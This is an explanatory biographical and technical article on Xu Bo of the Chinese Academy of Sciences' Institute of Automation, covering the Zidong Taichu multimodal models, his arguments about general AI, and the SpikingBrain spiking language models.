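# Xu Bo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation: Views on Large Models, General AI and Safety

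## Xu Bo, the Institute of Automation and its large models

Xu Bo (徐波) is a Chinese computer scientist, trained in speech recognition, who has directed the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), a state research institute in Beijing. Outside speech research, Xu is known mostly as the public face of Zidong Taichu, a family of AI models that CASIA first launched in July 2021. Xu has argued for building AI from several kinds of data at once, drawing on how the brain works, and using Chinese computing hardware. Little has appeared in Xu's own name, mainly launch speeches, interviews and a 2023 article written with the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, so readers can easily credit Xu with views that belong to the institute or a colleague.

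A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Its parameters are the numbers that set the strength of those connections, and training adjusts them gradually until the outputs fit the examples. A large model is a neural network with billions of parameters, which developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. A multimodal model handles several kinds of data together, such as text, images and speech. General AI (通用人工智能) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. There is no set number of parameters at which a large model becomes general AI, and people disagree about whether multimodal models lead there.

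### Career and posts

According to *Bo Xu*, a staff profile from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Xu took a first degree at Zhejiang University, then a master's and a doctorate at CASIA. Xu has also headed USTC's automation department. Xu became known for work on Mandarin speech recognition done at the end of the 1990s.

Speech recognisers of that period typically searched for the word sequence W that maximised P(A | W) × P(W), where A is the recorded sound. The first factor measures how well the sound fits the words, and the second measures how likely the word sequence is in the language. For the first factor, engineers commonly used triphones, which model each speech sound together with the sounds immediately before and after it, because these affect its pronunciation. Mandarin is harder to model because pitch also distinguishes words. For example, *mā* (mother)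 and *mǎ* (horse) differ only in tone. Xu proposed a tonal triphone, which includes tone in the unit, and a search algorithm that weighs acoustic, linguistic and intonation evidence together. USTC reports that this work won a first prize for best paper at a conference on Chinese spoken language processing.

Xu also represented China in C-STAR III, an international programme on speech translation. From 2005 the work was used to monitor radio and television broadcasts and to score spoken language automatically. All this comes from a profile by Xu's employer, so its praise should be discounted somewhat, but the outline is clear. Xu spent years combining different kinds of evidence about a single utterance, so the later interest in multimodal models is a smaller change than it might seem.

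The dates of Xu's posts are less certain. USTC lists Xu as "President of CASIA" without a starting year. The profile omits Xu's deanship of the AI school at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, the academy's own degree-granting university, and the dates of that post remain unconfirmed. A January 2025 report still called Xu director of the institute, but it is doubtful whether Xu held the title after that. In June 2026, Sina's *【企业风采】更懂世界杯！海淀全栈国产AI，你的专属球搭子来了！* (2026), a promotional company profile by a business federation in Beijing's Haidian district, referred to Xu as 时任所长, "director at the time". Xu had probably left the job by then, but the phrase establishes only that Xu was director when the events described took place, and a company profile tied to the football World Cup is not a notice of appointment.

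Xu Bo's papers are easy to confuse with those of a namesake. *Bo Xu(徐博)*, a student page at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, belongs to a different person, who began a doctorate at CASIA in 2007. The two names differ in their last Chinese character but are identical in English, so a CASIA affiliation is not enough to assign a paper to the director. A better test is the combination of affiliations that an online author index lists under *Bo Xu*: CASIA's pattern recognition laboratory, the automation department at USTC, and the academy's Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology. The index counts at least 495 papers between 1991 and 2024. Even if all of them are correctly assigned, such a total for the head of a large institute is little evidence of how much of any given paper Xu wrote.

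### What the institute does and what its director decides

CASIA worked on vision, speech and language long before large models existed. The state began funding a pattern recognition laboratory there in 1984, in its first batch of state key laboratories, and the laboratory opened in August 1987. According to the institute's own history, *模式识别国家重点实验室* ("State Key Laboratory of Pattern Recognition"), the laboratory mainly studied pattern recognition theory, image processing and computer vision, and speech and language processing. The institute therefore already had the specialists it needed when it decided to build a model that combined pictures, text and sound.

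The institute's research is now much broader. Qiao Hong, a robotics specialist at the institute, directs the national key laboratory for multimodal AI systems, according to Shenzhen University's *Hong Qiao*. CASIA is also a partner in a national laboratory for brain cognition and brain-inspired intelligence, which the science ministry approved in January 2025. That laboratory is based at the brain science centre listed among Xu's affiliations, according to Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026). Between October 2024 and April 2025, the institute's news page reported on how a macaque's brain controls its hand, a wearable magnetic brain stimulator, an electronic skin with a sense of touch, and a large model of gene data from several species.

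The head of an academy institute is ordinarily responsible for its overall direction, staff and money, and decides which big projects it will compete for, but doesn't direct all of its experiments. One of Xu's decisions about which projects to pursue is well documented, and it produced Zidong Taichu.

### Zidong Taichu from 2021 to 2026

The project began as a reaction to GPT-3, the text model that the American company OpenAI released in 2020. Wang Jinqiao, a computer vision researcher who came to CASIA as a doctoral student in 2004 and stayed, told the Haidian interviewers that many in the field were unimpressed at the time. But Wang's team saw that a single model trained to continue a text could translate, parse sentences and pick out names, which researchers had treated as separate problems for decades. Wang recalled seeing the "dawn of AGI" in this. The account does not attribute that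 phrase to Xu.

Sina does credit Xu with the next step, leading the institute's successful application to the academy, under its plan for 2021 to 2025, for a multimodal model. The computing hardware, the software framework and the model itself would all be Chinese. The team took the model's name from two Chinese phrases, about purple air coming from the east and the first parting of primordial chaos. In 2021 the institute set up a research centre for the model and merged its image, text and audio teams into it.

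According to the profile, the application was for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (千亿), but Wang, in the same piece, remembers applying for one with a trillion (万亿). Either Wang misremembered or the target later shrank.

The model was launched in July 2021 and claimed as a world first, though the claim has since circulated in several forms. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026) says it is "described as" the first model with 100 billion parameters to integrate text, images and audio. China Daily's *'Zidong Taichu' multimodal model 3.0 launched at OVC* (2024) calls it the first multimodal model with over 100 billion parameters. The Haidian profile limits the claim to Chinese-language models on a full-stack domestic base. China Daily's broader version looks wrong, because in June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had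 presented Wu Dao 2.0, which worked with text and images and had a stated 1.75 trillion parameters. The versions that specify audio or domestic hardware may well be right, but they and the parameter count for CASIA's model come from the institute and from outlets repeating it.

Xu presented version 2.0 in Shanghai on 16 June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. Baidu, Alibaba and the speech company iFlytek had released chatbots since March, and most of the excitement was about text. CASIA set its model apart by the kinds of data it took in. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023), version 2.0 added video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds, which are sets of measured points that trace the shapes of objects in space. The academy said the model had been used with MicroNeuro, a flexible robot for minimally invasive brain surgery, where it drew on sight and touch to help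 surgeons make decisions during an operation. It also described using the model to extract the key facts from legal cases within a second. The announcement included no trial results for either use, so both are better read as demonstrations than as established uses.

Version 3.0 came out in Wuhan on 26 November 2024, at a forum that the province's science department and the local high-tech zone hosted. China Daily describes its progress only in general terms, as "algorithm optimization, data processing, and model training", and mentions an award from that year's World Internet Conference. The company is slightly more specific, saying that version 3.0 focused on reasoning across types of data. Version 4.0, which followed by mid-2026, could zoom into, rotate or shift an image to make out details. Wang says the series became fuller, deeper and more interactive.

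On 15 September 2026 the company that sells Zidong Taichu published its latest model, ZDTaichu5.0-9B. It has about 9 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the number claimed for the original. It takes in text, images and video, and its makers intend it for spatial problems such as judging where things are, imagining a scene from another viewpoint and planning a robot's task. The company reports first place on eight of nine tests of spatial understanding among models under 10 billion parameters, according to Yicai's *紫东太初开源ZDTaichu5.0‑9B* (2026). That is a respectable result for a model of this size, but it is the company's own account and doesn't show how the model compares with much larger ones.

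Anyone can download the model from the online AI community of China's national supercomputing network. CASIA did not build it entirely from scratch. Zhao (2026) reports in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* that the model uses Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B for language and C-RADIOv4-H, from the American chipmaker Nvidia, for vision. Building on published models is normal practice and saves a great deal of money, but it means that the 2021 project's description as "full-stack domestic" does not apply to everything that now bears the name.

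The team has turned to applications in robotics and scientific research. It runs a training base in Beijing where staff collect data and teach humanoid robots jobs such as repairing electrical equipment. It also offers ScienceClaw, a software agent for researchers. Sina gives the example of a doctoral student looking for a new battery electrolyte. ScienceClaw would survey the past five years' papers, compare possible approaches and run simulated experiments, then send instructions for the laboratory work to a robot. The company also had ScienceClaw analyse football matches during the 2026 World Cup. The number of laboratories using ScienceClaw is not public.

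### Who led what

Wang's name appears on far more of this work than Xu's. Wang has been executive deputy director of the model centre, a title that Chinese institutions usually give to the person who runs a unit day to day. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wang is also deputy chief engineer of CASIA, heads Wuhan AI Research and chairs the company. The centre at CASIA does the theory, Wuhan AI Research handles key technologies and engineering, and the company, which registered in early 2024, makes products. Wuhan AI Research was CASIA's partner in developing the model, which helps explain why version 3.0 was launched in Wuhan.

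Xu therefore "led" Zidong Taichu only in a limited sense. Xu headed the institute when it committed itself to the project, led the bid for the academy's backing, and appeared on stage for version 2.0. The account of the bid comes from a promotional profile, but it is more credible than that suggests, because the profile celebrates Wang and its writer had no obvious reason to credit someone else. The profile does not show that Xu led the engineering, and its memories of crashed training runs and servers that needed watching are Wang's. Xu's words about the model are best read as those of a research director explaining the institute's bet, and technical choices in the later versions should be credited to Wang's team unless a source ties them to Xu.

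The same caution applies to Panshi (磐石, "bedrock"; ScienceOne in English), CASIA's foundation model for science, which is a separate project from the company's ScienceClaw. The Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed the Panshi team as one of its teams of the year in its list of proposed commendations for 2025, *2025 年中国科学院年度人物和年度团队拟表彰名单*. The entry names the institute and the project but no individual members. If Xu was still director while the team did the work, it worked under Xu's general authority, but the commendation is not evidence that Xu contributed to the model.

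## Xu's case for multimodal models as a route to general AI

Xu gave the fullest version of the argument on 9 July 2021, when he presented the first Zidong Taichu at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The model appeared as Xiaochu, a virtual character that composed a poem about a heavenly palace, summarised a video of a rocket launch and answered a question about an astronaut in a photograph. Science and Technology Daily (2021) reported Xu's explanation of why this mattered in *图片、文字、语音都能理解 这个AI平台是“全能”选手*.

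### The argument of July 2021

Developers at the time usually trained a separate model for each task, such as transcribing calls or finding tumours in scans. Xu predicted that "big data + large model + multimodality" would change this, and that multimodal models would become a platform shared by many fields. A model trained on broad data learns things that many tasks need, such as grammar or the look of common objects, so each new task takes only a little further training. That is a good argument for large models, but by itself it gives no reason to add pictures and sound, since OpenAI had already made much the same case with GPT-3, a text-only model.

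Xu added them so that one model could represent images, text and speech in the same way. A representation here is the set of numbers a network computes from an input and then works with. If a picture of a dog, the word "dog" and the sound of someone saying it all lead to similar numbers, whatever the model learns from one can help with the others. Xu called this unified representation a breakthrough and credited it to the addition of speech, since earlier models had mostly combined pictures and text.

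Xu then argued that learning from the three kinds of data together improves both understanding and generation. The model could learn many tasks jointly, without human-labelled examples, and adapt quickly to data from other fields. Xiaochu's performance did not prove these benefits, though the newspaper treated it as vivid proof. Proof would require comparing a model trained on all three kinds of data with an otherwise identical one trained on a single kind, and the launch report has no such comparison.

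Xu concluded modestly that multimodal models were "an exploration of a path towards general AI" (迈向通用人工智能路径的探索), which leaves open whether the path leads there. The product's description, a "cross-modal general AI platform", sounds much bolder, though some of that may be due to translation. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out that 通用人工智能 can also mean "general-purpose" AI. In that sense, the description refers to a platform that does many jobs, which is roughly what Xu was offering.

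### From a photograph to speech

Suppose the model receives a photograph of a dog on a beach, the caption "a dog runs along the beach", and a recording of someone describing the scene. It first passes each one through an encoder, a network that turns raw data into lists of numbers called vectors. Typically, the image encoder produces a vector for each region of the picture, the text encoder for each word or part of a word, and the audio encoder for each short slice of sound.

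Those vectors are not comparable at first, because each encoder has its own scheme. Training has to bring them into a shared space, where items that belong together point in similar directions. A standard measure of this, which also appears in CASIA's own research, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides that sum by the product of their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no overlap. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the photograph is (3, 4), the right caption is (4, 3), the recording is (5, 12), and a wrong caption, "a cat sleeps on a sofa", is (0, 5).

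| Compared with the photograph | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Right caption | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| Recording | (15 + 48) / (5 × 13) | 0.97 |
| Wrong caption | (0 + 20) / (5 × 5) | 0.80 |

The right items score highest, but the cat caption's score is too close to the right caption's. A common training method turns the two captions' scores into probabilities. It divides each score by a small constant, here 0.1, and raises e to the result, so the right caption gets e^9.6 / (e^9.6 + e^8), or about 83%. The training program then adjusts the encoders to raise that probability. If the cat caption's score fell to 0.5 while the right caption's stayed the same, the probability would rise to about 99%. Repeating this over a huge number of examples gives the model a space in which a photograph can be used to find its caption or its recording.

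Finding an existing recording only takes search, but making new speech requires a decoder, a network that turns vectors back into data. A speech decoder can predict the sound piece by piece from the photograph's vectors, and a synthesiser then produces the audible wave. An easier method is to have a text decoder write "a dog runs along the beach" and ordinary text-to-speech software read it out. A listener at a launch could not tell which method the presenters had used.

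Xu said that Zidong Taichu was the first to generate speech from images and images from speech. That claim is doubtful, because researchers elsewhere had already published systems that describe pictures aloud without producing text in between. It is also unclear how Zidong Taichu did it.

### What CASIA published

The best technical evidence is a 2021 CASIA paper, *OPT* (Omni-Perception Pre-Trainer). Its authors, who do not include Xu, posted it on 1 July and revised it three days before the launch. The paper covers the same three kinds of data and very probably describes the research behind Zidong Taichu, though perhaps not the exact system shown at the launch.

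*OPT* has separate encoders for text, images and audio. A cross-modal encoder processes their output vectors together, so the word "dog" can be combined with information from the matching part of the picture and moment in the recording. One decoder then produces text and another produces images.

The team trained the network at three levels. At the level of tokens, the small pieces into which the encoders divide their inputs, the team hid some pieces and had the network predict them from the rest. At the level of modalities, the network reconstructed a whole text or picture with help from the other inputs. At the level of samples, the team mixed in items from elsewhere and had the network judge which of the picture, text and recording belonged together. The training data consisted of 641,716 matched sets of image, text and audio. The team reports promising results on tasks that involve both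 understanding and generation, which supports Xu's claim that images, text and audio can share a model.

*OPT* doesn't support everything Xu said that week. It describes a model with no audio decoder and leaves audio generation for future work. The image-to-speech feature therefore needed something beyond the published design, perhaps a speech synthesiser reading the model's sentences, or a newer version that the team had not yet written up.

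The phrase "one large model" also needs some qualification, because the series looks more like a family of connected models than a single network that does everything. The launch report describes separate pretrained models for Chinese text, speech and vision, which the institute joined through a shared representation. The series later gained a separate Chinese text-to-image diffusion model, *Taichu-GLIDE*, which Huawei Ascend built with CASIA and Wuhan AI Research.

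### Cheaper data, and more kinds of it

A matched set of photograph, caption and recording is expensive because somebody has to collect all three and check that they agree. The web has far more loosely related material, such as a news article that barely mentions what the photograph beside it shows. Xu's team said it could train on loosely related data with all three modalities or any two of them, which reduced the cost of collection and cleaning.

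Pairs help because the model can connect two kinds of data through a third. If one collection links pictures with text and another links speech with text, the model can connect pictures to speech without seeing a matched set of all three. Collections of pairs can also be much larger. OpenAI trained CLIP, an image and text model it released in January 2021, on 400 million pairs, more than 600 times the number of matched sets in *OPT*. But the model learns less from each pair, since the text may have little to do with the picture. *OPT* also leaves unpaired data for future work, so there is little public evidence on how well CASIA's method performed.

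At the 2023 launch of version 2.0, Xu based his case for multimodal models on what users had asked for. According to MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0*, a write-up by the makers of the software framework behind the model, factories needed to process temperature, humidity, pressure and liquid levels, while hospitals had tables of test results alongside several kinds of scan. Of the new data types, video carries motion and the order of events, and sensor signals record things cameras can't capture. A 3D point cloud gives distances, so a model can tell a small cup nearby from a large one further away, though the two may look the same in a photograph. Xu's demonstrations included telling Beethoven's story from the *Moonlight Sonata* and finding positions in a three-dimensional scene.

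All this makes a better product, but it is weaker evidence that multimodal models are a route to general AI. A model that reads pressure gauges is more useful in a factory but doesn't necessarily reason better, and a developer could often just type the readings in as text. Xu also claimed more broadly that multimodal abilities are essential to how people learn and interact. Wang Jinqiao had made a similar argument in a talk the month before. MindSpore's *From Perception to Cognition*, an account of that talk, compares the model to an infant learning from images, sounds and words, and contrasts it with models built mainly on text. The comparison is limited because people born blind or deaf still develop general intelligence, which suggests that no particular sense is essential, though they do learn by touching things and moving around.

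### The 2023 article with Mu-ming Poo

Later that year Xu wrote a short article on the route to general AI with Poo, who directed the academy's brain science centre. It is surprisingly positive about language models, given that Xu headed an institute that had decided against relying on text. In *Large language models and brain-inspired general intelligence*, Xu and Poo (2023) write that ChatGPT and GPT-4 "point to a feasible approach for developing AGI". They add that these models have largely passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation, and that their abilities are still growing "without an upper bound identified".

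They next propose embodiment, which means joining such models to robots so that they learn by perceiving and acting. A model that learns from recorded data, such as videos of cups falling, is limited to what happened to be filmed. A robot can push the cup, watch what happens and try again with less force. Because it chose the push, it can separate cause from coincidence.

Xu and Poo support this prospect by citing a 2022 paper on Gato, a Google DeepMind network that could play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato is good evidence that one network can handle very different tasks, including physical ones. But DeepMind trained it on recorded examples of other systems and people doing the tasks, so it is poor evidence for learning through interaction. Xu and Poo cared most about that step, which had therefore yet to be achieved.

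Most of the article concerns the energy large models use and what engineers might borrow from the brain, and it ends with a call for global governance. It has two authors and no statement of who wrote what, so it is impossible to tell how much of the optimism about language models was Xu's. But Xu is a named author, and the article marks a change of emphasis since 2021. It treats language models as the starting point and robots as the source of the experience those models lack, and it hardly mentions combining pictures, text and speech.

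### Is Xu a sceptic?

Hannas and colleagues at CSET placed Xu and Poo among leading Chinese scientists whose statements show "a high degree of skepticism" that language models can reach general AI by themselves. Their sentence about the pair fairly reports the belief that embodiment and contact with the environment will help language models grow towards general AI, but it is misplaced among expressions of skepticism. Xu and Poo say only that robots could make language models more general and powerful, not that the models would fail without bodies.

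The quotation CSET chose makes them look more doubtful than they were. It concerns replacing backpropagation, the standard method of training a network by working backwards from its errors, with methods closer to the brain's. In the article, that proposal is part of a discussion of cost and efficiency, and has little to do with any limit on what language models can do. CSET left out the article's references to a "feasible approach" and to the lack of an upper bound. Xu would be better described as wanting to add to language models than as a sceptic.

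An endnote in the report says that images, video and audio are only different inputs and outputs, which "do not fundamentally augment the models' 'intelligence'". If that is right, the central claim of Xu's 2021 argument is wrong. The endnote cites no experiment, so its claim, like Xu's, is only an assertion. It is strange that the report counts Xu as an ally but dismisses in an endnote the multimodal models Xu's institute had spent years building.

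Zhu Songchun, who founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, argues that continuing to enlarge existing models "cannot achieve general artificial intelligence", in words quoted by CSET. Zhu compares China's large models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zhu's reasons include the models' lack of a cognitive architecture, meaning an overall design for how a mind perceives, reasons and sets goals, and their weakness in causal and mathematical reasoning. Xu and Poo agree that adding ever more units and connections is a crude way to build a network, but they don't rule out reaching general AI that way.

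### How the argument looks in 2026

The idea of one model for many tasks has held up best, but not quite in the form Xu presented. *从多模态预训练到多模态大模型* (Li Zejun, Zhang Jiwen and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Fudan University, describes how early multimodal models were a useful starting point for developers but still needed separate tuning for each task. Models built around a language model then proved far more flexible. The latest version of Zidong Taichu is also built this way, using Alibaba's language model. Text turned out to be a better backbone than the 2021 argument implied, which fits the article with Poo fairly well.

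Robots are a harder test for multimodal models. In July 2026 the Chinese robot maker AgiBot came top of a Fudan ranking, scoring 85.21 with a model that links sight, hearing, speech and movement, according to Science and Technology Daily's *让机器人“看听说动”一体化* (2026). But the ranking measures understanding across several modalities, not whether a robot can do a physical task such as cleaning a kitchen. In December Zhang Siwei reported in *全模态仿生大脑模型探寻具身智能可行路线* (2026) that robots' control of their bodies was improving fast while their general abilities lagged. Most service robots still followed pre-programmed steps and coped badly when their surroundings changed. Zhang describes an industry consensus that putting a language or multimodal model straight into a robot is not enough.

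That article is about a company selling its own robot "brain", so the company benefits from the diagnosis. The diagnosis is still a problem for anyone who read Xu and Poo as saying that a good language model plus a robot body would nearly be enough. It is less of a problem for the multimodal approach, since the company's alternative also combines many kinds of data and differs mainly in how tightly it connects perception to decisions.

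Gasgoo's *From "Imagining the Future" to "Getting the Work Done"* (2026) offers a likely reason for the gap. AI's successes in writing, coding and making images drew on knowledge that people had already put online, but there was no comparable record of physical skills, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Wang's team now collects such data at its robot training base, which suggests that the bottleneck is experience of physical action more than the number of input types.

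Progress in mathematics and software is a stronger challenge to Xu's case. By late 2026 AI had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and it could often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nearly all of that work is in symbols. These results have weakened Zhu's complaint about mathematical reasoning, although the narrower claim about enlarging existing models is harder to judge, because developers also changed how they train them. Xu does not appear to have commented on these results.

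The linguist Yuan Yulin (袁毓林, 2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？*, had offered an explanation of how models could learn so much from text. People write constantly about putting things on tables and what they do when hungry, so a model trained on their words can build an approximate picture of objects and sensations without direct experience of them. Yuan concludes that language models could still reach general AI. The argument seems right for much everyday knowledge, but less convincing for skills that people rarely manage to put into words, such as judging by feel whether a screw is about to strip.

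The results in mathematics do not prove that text alone is enough, since the leading models also train on images. The results also come from fields with unusually good feedback, where a proof checker or a software test shows clearly whether each attempt worked. Learning from that feedback is closer to the trial and error Xu and Poo wanted from robots than to matching photographs with captions. On present evidence, many modalities look necessary for a robot or a surgical assistant. They probably help with reasoning too, but whether reasoning requires them is unproven. How much that weakens Xu's case depends largely on how many of the "cognitive tasks" in the definition of general AI involve the physical world.

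## Brain-inspired networks, energy use and Chinese chips

In their 2023 article, Xu and Poo call energy use one of the biggest concerns about language models and propose addressing it by making AI work more like a brain. CASIA has since built models partly along these lines, with Xu as a supervisor, so readers can compare the proposal with published experiments.

### The energy argument of 2023

Developers train a model once, but users then run it over and over. Xu and Poo cite an estimate of about $1.7 million for training ChatGPT on rented cloud servers, and about 0.177 cents for processing 1,000 tokens of a user's text. Running costs therefore overtake the training cost after

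$1,700,000 / $0.00177 ≈ 960 million requests

of 1,000 tokens each. A service with 10 million such requests a day would get there in a little over three months. Xu and Poo also cite an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that replacing Google search with ChatGPT would take more than 4 million of Nvidia's A100 chips.

These are other people's estimates from 2023, and the first two are in money, not energy. A cloud price also covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, and the article never converts it into kilowatt-hours. The chip count is easier to convert, since an A100 draws up to about 400 watts. Four million of them would need up to about 1.6 gigawatts before cooling. That is a lot of electricity, but by 2026 companies were building single data-centre sites of around a gigawatt.

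Xu and Poo concluded that the energy cost "undoubtedly constrains the commercialization" of language models. This has held up poorly as a prediction. Commercial use grew enormously, companies spent heavily on data centres, and by July 2026 Chinese suppliers were complaining that they couldn't keep up with demand. Yang Jie (杨洁, 2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, quoted Dong Longfei of the chipmaker Moore Threads, who compared the shortage of computing power to a shortage of cement during a railway boom. Dong sells chips, so he has reason to exaggerate demand, but the spending on data centres also suggests that demand is high. The weaker claim that energy makes AI more expensive and limits what can run on a phone or a robot's battery still looks right.

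Xu and Poo cite the brain as evidence that much greater energy efficiency is possible. It has 86 billion nerve cells and trillions of connections, and runs on about 20 watts. Over twenty years it uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours, while a widely cited estimate for training GPT-3 is nearly 1.3 million. But unlike a brain, a trained model can be copied and used by millions of people, so the fair comparison would be energy per task, which Xu and Poo don't give.

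Xu and Poo attribute the brain's efficiency to its design. A brain has many types of nerve cell, and particular types connect selectively to others, while builders of language models mostly add units, layers and connections. They suggest that engineers borrow from new maps of the brain's cell types and wiring.

Xu and Poo also want to change how networks learn. Backpropagation carries error information back through every layer and usually requires the computer to store intermediate results from the forward pass. A local rule adjusts each connection using only the activity around it. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, for example, a connection typically strengthens if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens if it fires just after. Xu and Poo write that such rules could improve or even replace backpropagation, and they allow for combining the two. They offer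 no evidence that local rules alone can train a large language model.

### What a spiking neuron does

The article's last proposal is to run spiking neural networks on neuromorphic chips, which keep memory and processing close together as the brain does. A unit in such a network adds up its inputs and sends nothing until the total reaches a threshold. It then sends one pulse, or spike, and resets. In this invented example, the threshold is 1 and the reset subtracts 1 from the total.

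| Step | Input | Total | Spike? | Total after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | No | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | No | 0.3 |

Many versions also let the total leak away between steps, as it does in a nerve cell.

Spiking networks may save energy because they need less arithmetic to combine a unit's inputs. Suppose a unit receives input from four others through connections with strengths 0.2, 0.7, −0.4 and 0.5. In an ordinary network, all four send a number, such as 0.9 or 0.3, and the chip multiplies each number by its connection strength and adds the results. In a spiking network, perhaps only the second unit has fired. A spike counts as 1, so the chip just adds 0.7 and can skip the other three connections.

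Adding small whole numbers takes far less energy than multiplying long decimals, and skipping a connection can also avoid fetching its strength from memory. But ordinary graphics chips (GPUs) process large blocks of numbers together, including zeros, so they gain little from silent units. A single spike also carries very little information, so a unit may need several steps to send a precise value.

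### SpikingBrain 1.0

In September 2025 a team at CASIA released two language models with spiking units. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists Xu and Guoqi Li, a CASIA specialist in brain-inspired computing, as the project's supervisors. Xu also helped discuss and analyse the results, but other team members designed the models, the spiking units and the training.

The team built both models by converting Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rather than training from scratch. The main change was to its attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. In standard attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. SpikingBrain-7B alternates between layers that relate each token only to about the previous 4,000 and layers that compress all earlier text into a fixed-size summary, so computation grows only in proportion to the text's length.

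SpikingBrain-76B keeps standard attention in four of its 28 layers. It has several copies of parts of the original network, and training turns these copies into different "experts". Only about 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters are active for any one token.

Conversion took about 150 billion tokens of further training, which Pan and colleagues estimate is under 2% of what a comparable model needs from scratch. So little was enough because Alibaba had already trained Qwen on 18 trillion tokens. The team trained on hundreds of C550 chips from the Chinese company MetaX, and one run lasted more than two weeks without interruption.

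The scores below are for the converted models before the team added spikes. Qwen's scores differ slightly between the two columns because the team used different testing software.

| Test | SpikingBrain-7B / Qwen | SpikingBrain-76B / Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.8 / 74.2 | 73.6 / 75.3 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 71.6 / 81.7 | 78.8 / 81.5 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 69.8 / 81.6 | 78.9 / 81.7 |
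| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 70.9 / 72.8 | 73.3 / 73.4 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 43.3 / 44.0 | 42.0 / 43.6 |

The smaller model loses a good deal of knowledge. The larger one performs nearly as well as Qwen, but it has about ten times as many parameters as the model it was built from.

The best-known result is that SpikingBrain-7B starts answering more than 100 times faster than Qwen when the input is 4 million tokens long. The team measured SpikingBrain's time at that length, about 1.07 seconds, but extrapolated Qwen's from shorter inputs. At 1 million tokens it measured both, and SpikingBrain was 26.5 times faster. These tests ran on Nvidia H100s, not MetaX chips. On a single MetaX chip, SpikingBrain took 16 seconds to read 128,000 tokens and write a short answer, while Qwen took 38. At 32,000 tokens, SpikingBrain was slightly slower than Qwen.

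The model's speed came from the new attention rather than the spikes. Pan and colleagues tested each change separately on a smaller model. The new attention cut the wait at 128,000 tokens from 12.6 seconds to 4.7, and adding spikes left it unchanged. But the new attention also lowered the score from 98 to 44 in a test of finding one fact hidden in 8,000 tokens of text. More training might recover much of that loss, but a model that reads 4 million tokens quickly is less useful if it can't find things in them.

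The spiking itself works by rounding. The program sets a threshold from the average size of the numbers in a layer, then converts each number into a count of spikes:

threshold = average size / 3

spikes = number / threshold, rounded

If the average size is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2, so the number 1.0 becomes five spikes. To use fewer spikes, the system can write five in binary, as 101, and send two spikes over three time steps. On a GPU, however, it calculates with the whole number 5 and produces no spikes. Converting values to whole numbers in this way, together with storing the model's weights as 8-bit whole numbers, lowered average accuracy by one to two percentage points.

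Pan and colleagues estimate the energy saving from the number of spikes. Their 7B model uses an average of 1.13 spikes per value, and each spike requires adding an 8-bit number, which takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), for a total of 0.034 picojoules per value. An ordinary 16-bit multiplication and addition uses 1.5 picojoules, over 40 times as much. The 8-bit version of that operation uses only 0.23 picojoules, 6.8 times the spiking model's figure, so a large part of the estimated saving comes from using shorter numbers, which ordinary chips can do too.

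Nobody measured either saving on a working chip. The team acknowledges that the estimate leaves out the circuits needed to detect and route spikes, and that a real chip fetches memory in blocks, so it often couldn't skip the silent connections. SpikingBrain also tests only a small part of the ideas in the 2023 article. It learned by conventional gradient training, not local rules, and its builders did not design it from a map of the brain's cell types. They compare its compressed summaries to memory and its experts to specialised brain circuits, but these are loose analogies for methods that other AI developers also use.

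### SpikingBrain 2.0

*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) followed in April 2026, with Xu and Li again as corresponding authors. The team converted a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B, into a language model with about 5 billion parameters, and made another version that also takes images. The language conversion needed only 14 billion tokens before fine-tuning, and the two conversions together took fewer than 7,000 A100 chip-hours.

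The changes to attention are less drastic than in the earlier model. Of 36 layers, 26 use several compressed summaries and update only the relevant ones. Nine keep the whole text available but use only selected blocks, and the last layer uses standard attention. On MMLU the model scored 69.0, against 73.1 for Qwen3-4B. The gap was wider on a test with 32,000 tokens of text, at 50.9 against 62.3, a weakness in a model whose main selling point is handling long inputs.

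At 4 million tokens, version 2.0 produced its first output in 46 seconds, about 10 times faster than Qwen, which took 471 seconds. This speedup is much smaller than the one reported for version 1.0, but it is better supported because the team measured both version 2.0 and Qwen.

The energy claim also became smaller and better supported. The team designed a circuit for spiking arithmetic and simulated it running on real inputs from the network. It drew 46–48% less power than a conventional 8-bit design, a saving of slightly under twofold, compared with nearly sevenfold in the earlier estimate. Even this may overstate the energy saved, because the circuit takes in each number's bits one after another, so it could draw less power but take longer to finish the same work. The comparison doesn't give energy per finished calculation.

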